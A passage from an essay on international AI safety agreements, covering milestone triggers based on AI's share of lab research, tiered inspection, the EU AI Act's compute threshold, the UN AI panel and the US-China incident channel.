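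The milestone could also arrive before anyone is ready. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026. If that share kept rising by as many percentage points a month as it had since February, it would reach 50% in about six months. If it kept growing by the same factor each month instead, it would reach 50% in about five weeks, only slightly longer than the 30-day wait in the draft.

Supporters of a dormant duty can reply that the lower tiers could start before the halt. Arden and Belmar could begin measurements and visits and set up a permanent contact point on the day the agreement takes effect. Once AI systems lead a quarter of the work at any laboratory, the agreement could require each state to announce large training runs in advance and admit resident inspectors. Only the halt would depend on two indicators. By Anthropic's count, the middle tier would already have started in August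 2026.

Scher and colleagues sketch something similar as one possible path to their own treaty. It begins with declarations and limited information sharing, moves on to secure channels and yearly confidential disclosures about important systems, and sets binding limits only later. They concede that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

The reply is convincing about monitoring. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network has worked for decades even though the ban is not in force, and inspectors who already know a laboratory will recognize a change sooner. The reply is less convincing about the halt, because a sudden jump could take a laboratory through the middle tier in weeks. Anyone who thinks such a jump is likely and its results would be irreversible has good reason to prefer limits from the start. But a dormant halt may be the only kind that governments would accept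 if they doubt the danger.

### Arrangements that already exist

The European Union's AI Act has a working trigger of this kind. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes, the act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from independent experts. It can revise the threshold as well, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six.

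These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. They bind any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, but they do not bind the American or Chinese governments. The trigger also measures computing power, so the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace would not have set it off.

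The UN's scientific panel on AI could supply the regular assessments. UN members promised to create it in their 2024 Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 over American objections. The panel is to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. Its findings bind nobody, and unlike the ozone treaty's panels, it does not report to governments that can turn them into binding limits. The American objections also make it an awkward choice for a treaty that needs the United States.

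The United States and China announced an incident channel in September 2026, which is the closest thing to a link between the two main rivals. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where China writes "AI". Both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, but neither statement defines an incident.

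The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says the line would help if one country's AI agents got into the other's critical infrastructure, because the first country's government would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack. An incident trigger could use such a channel unchanged. A milestone trigger would need a further promise, because a laboratory that passes 50% has not had an incident.

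On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This agreement is recorded only in the US Treasury Secretary's televised remarks, not in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working, and nothing published so far obliges either to use it. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
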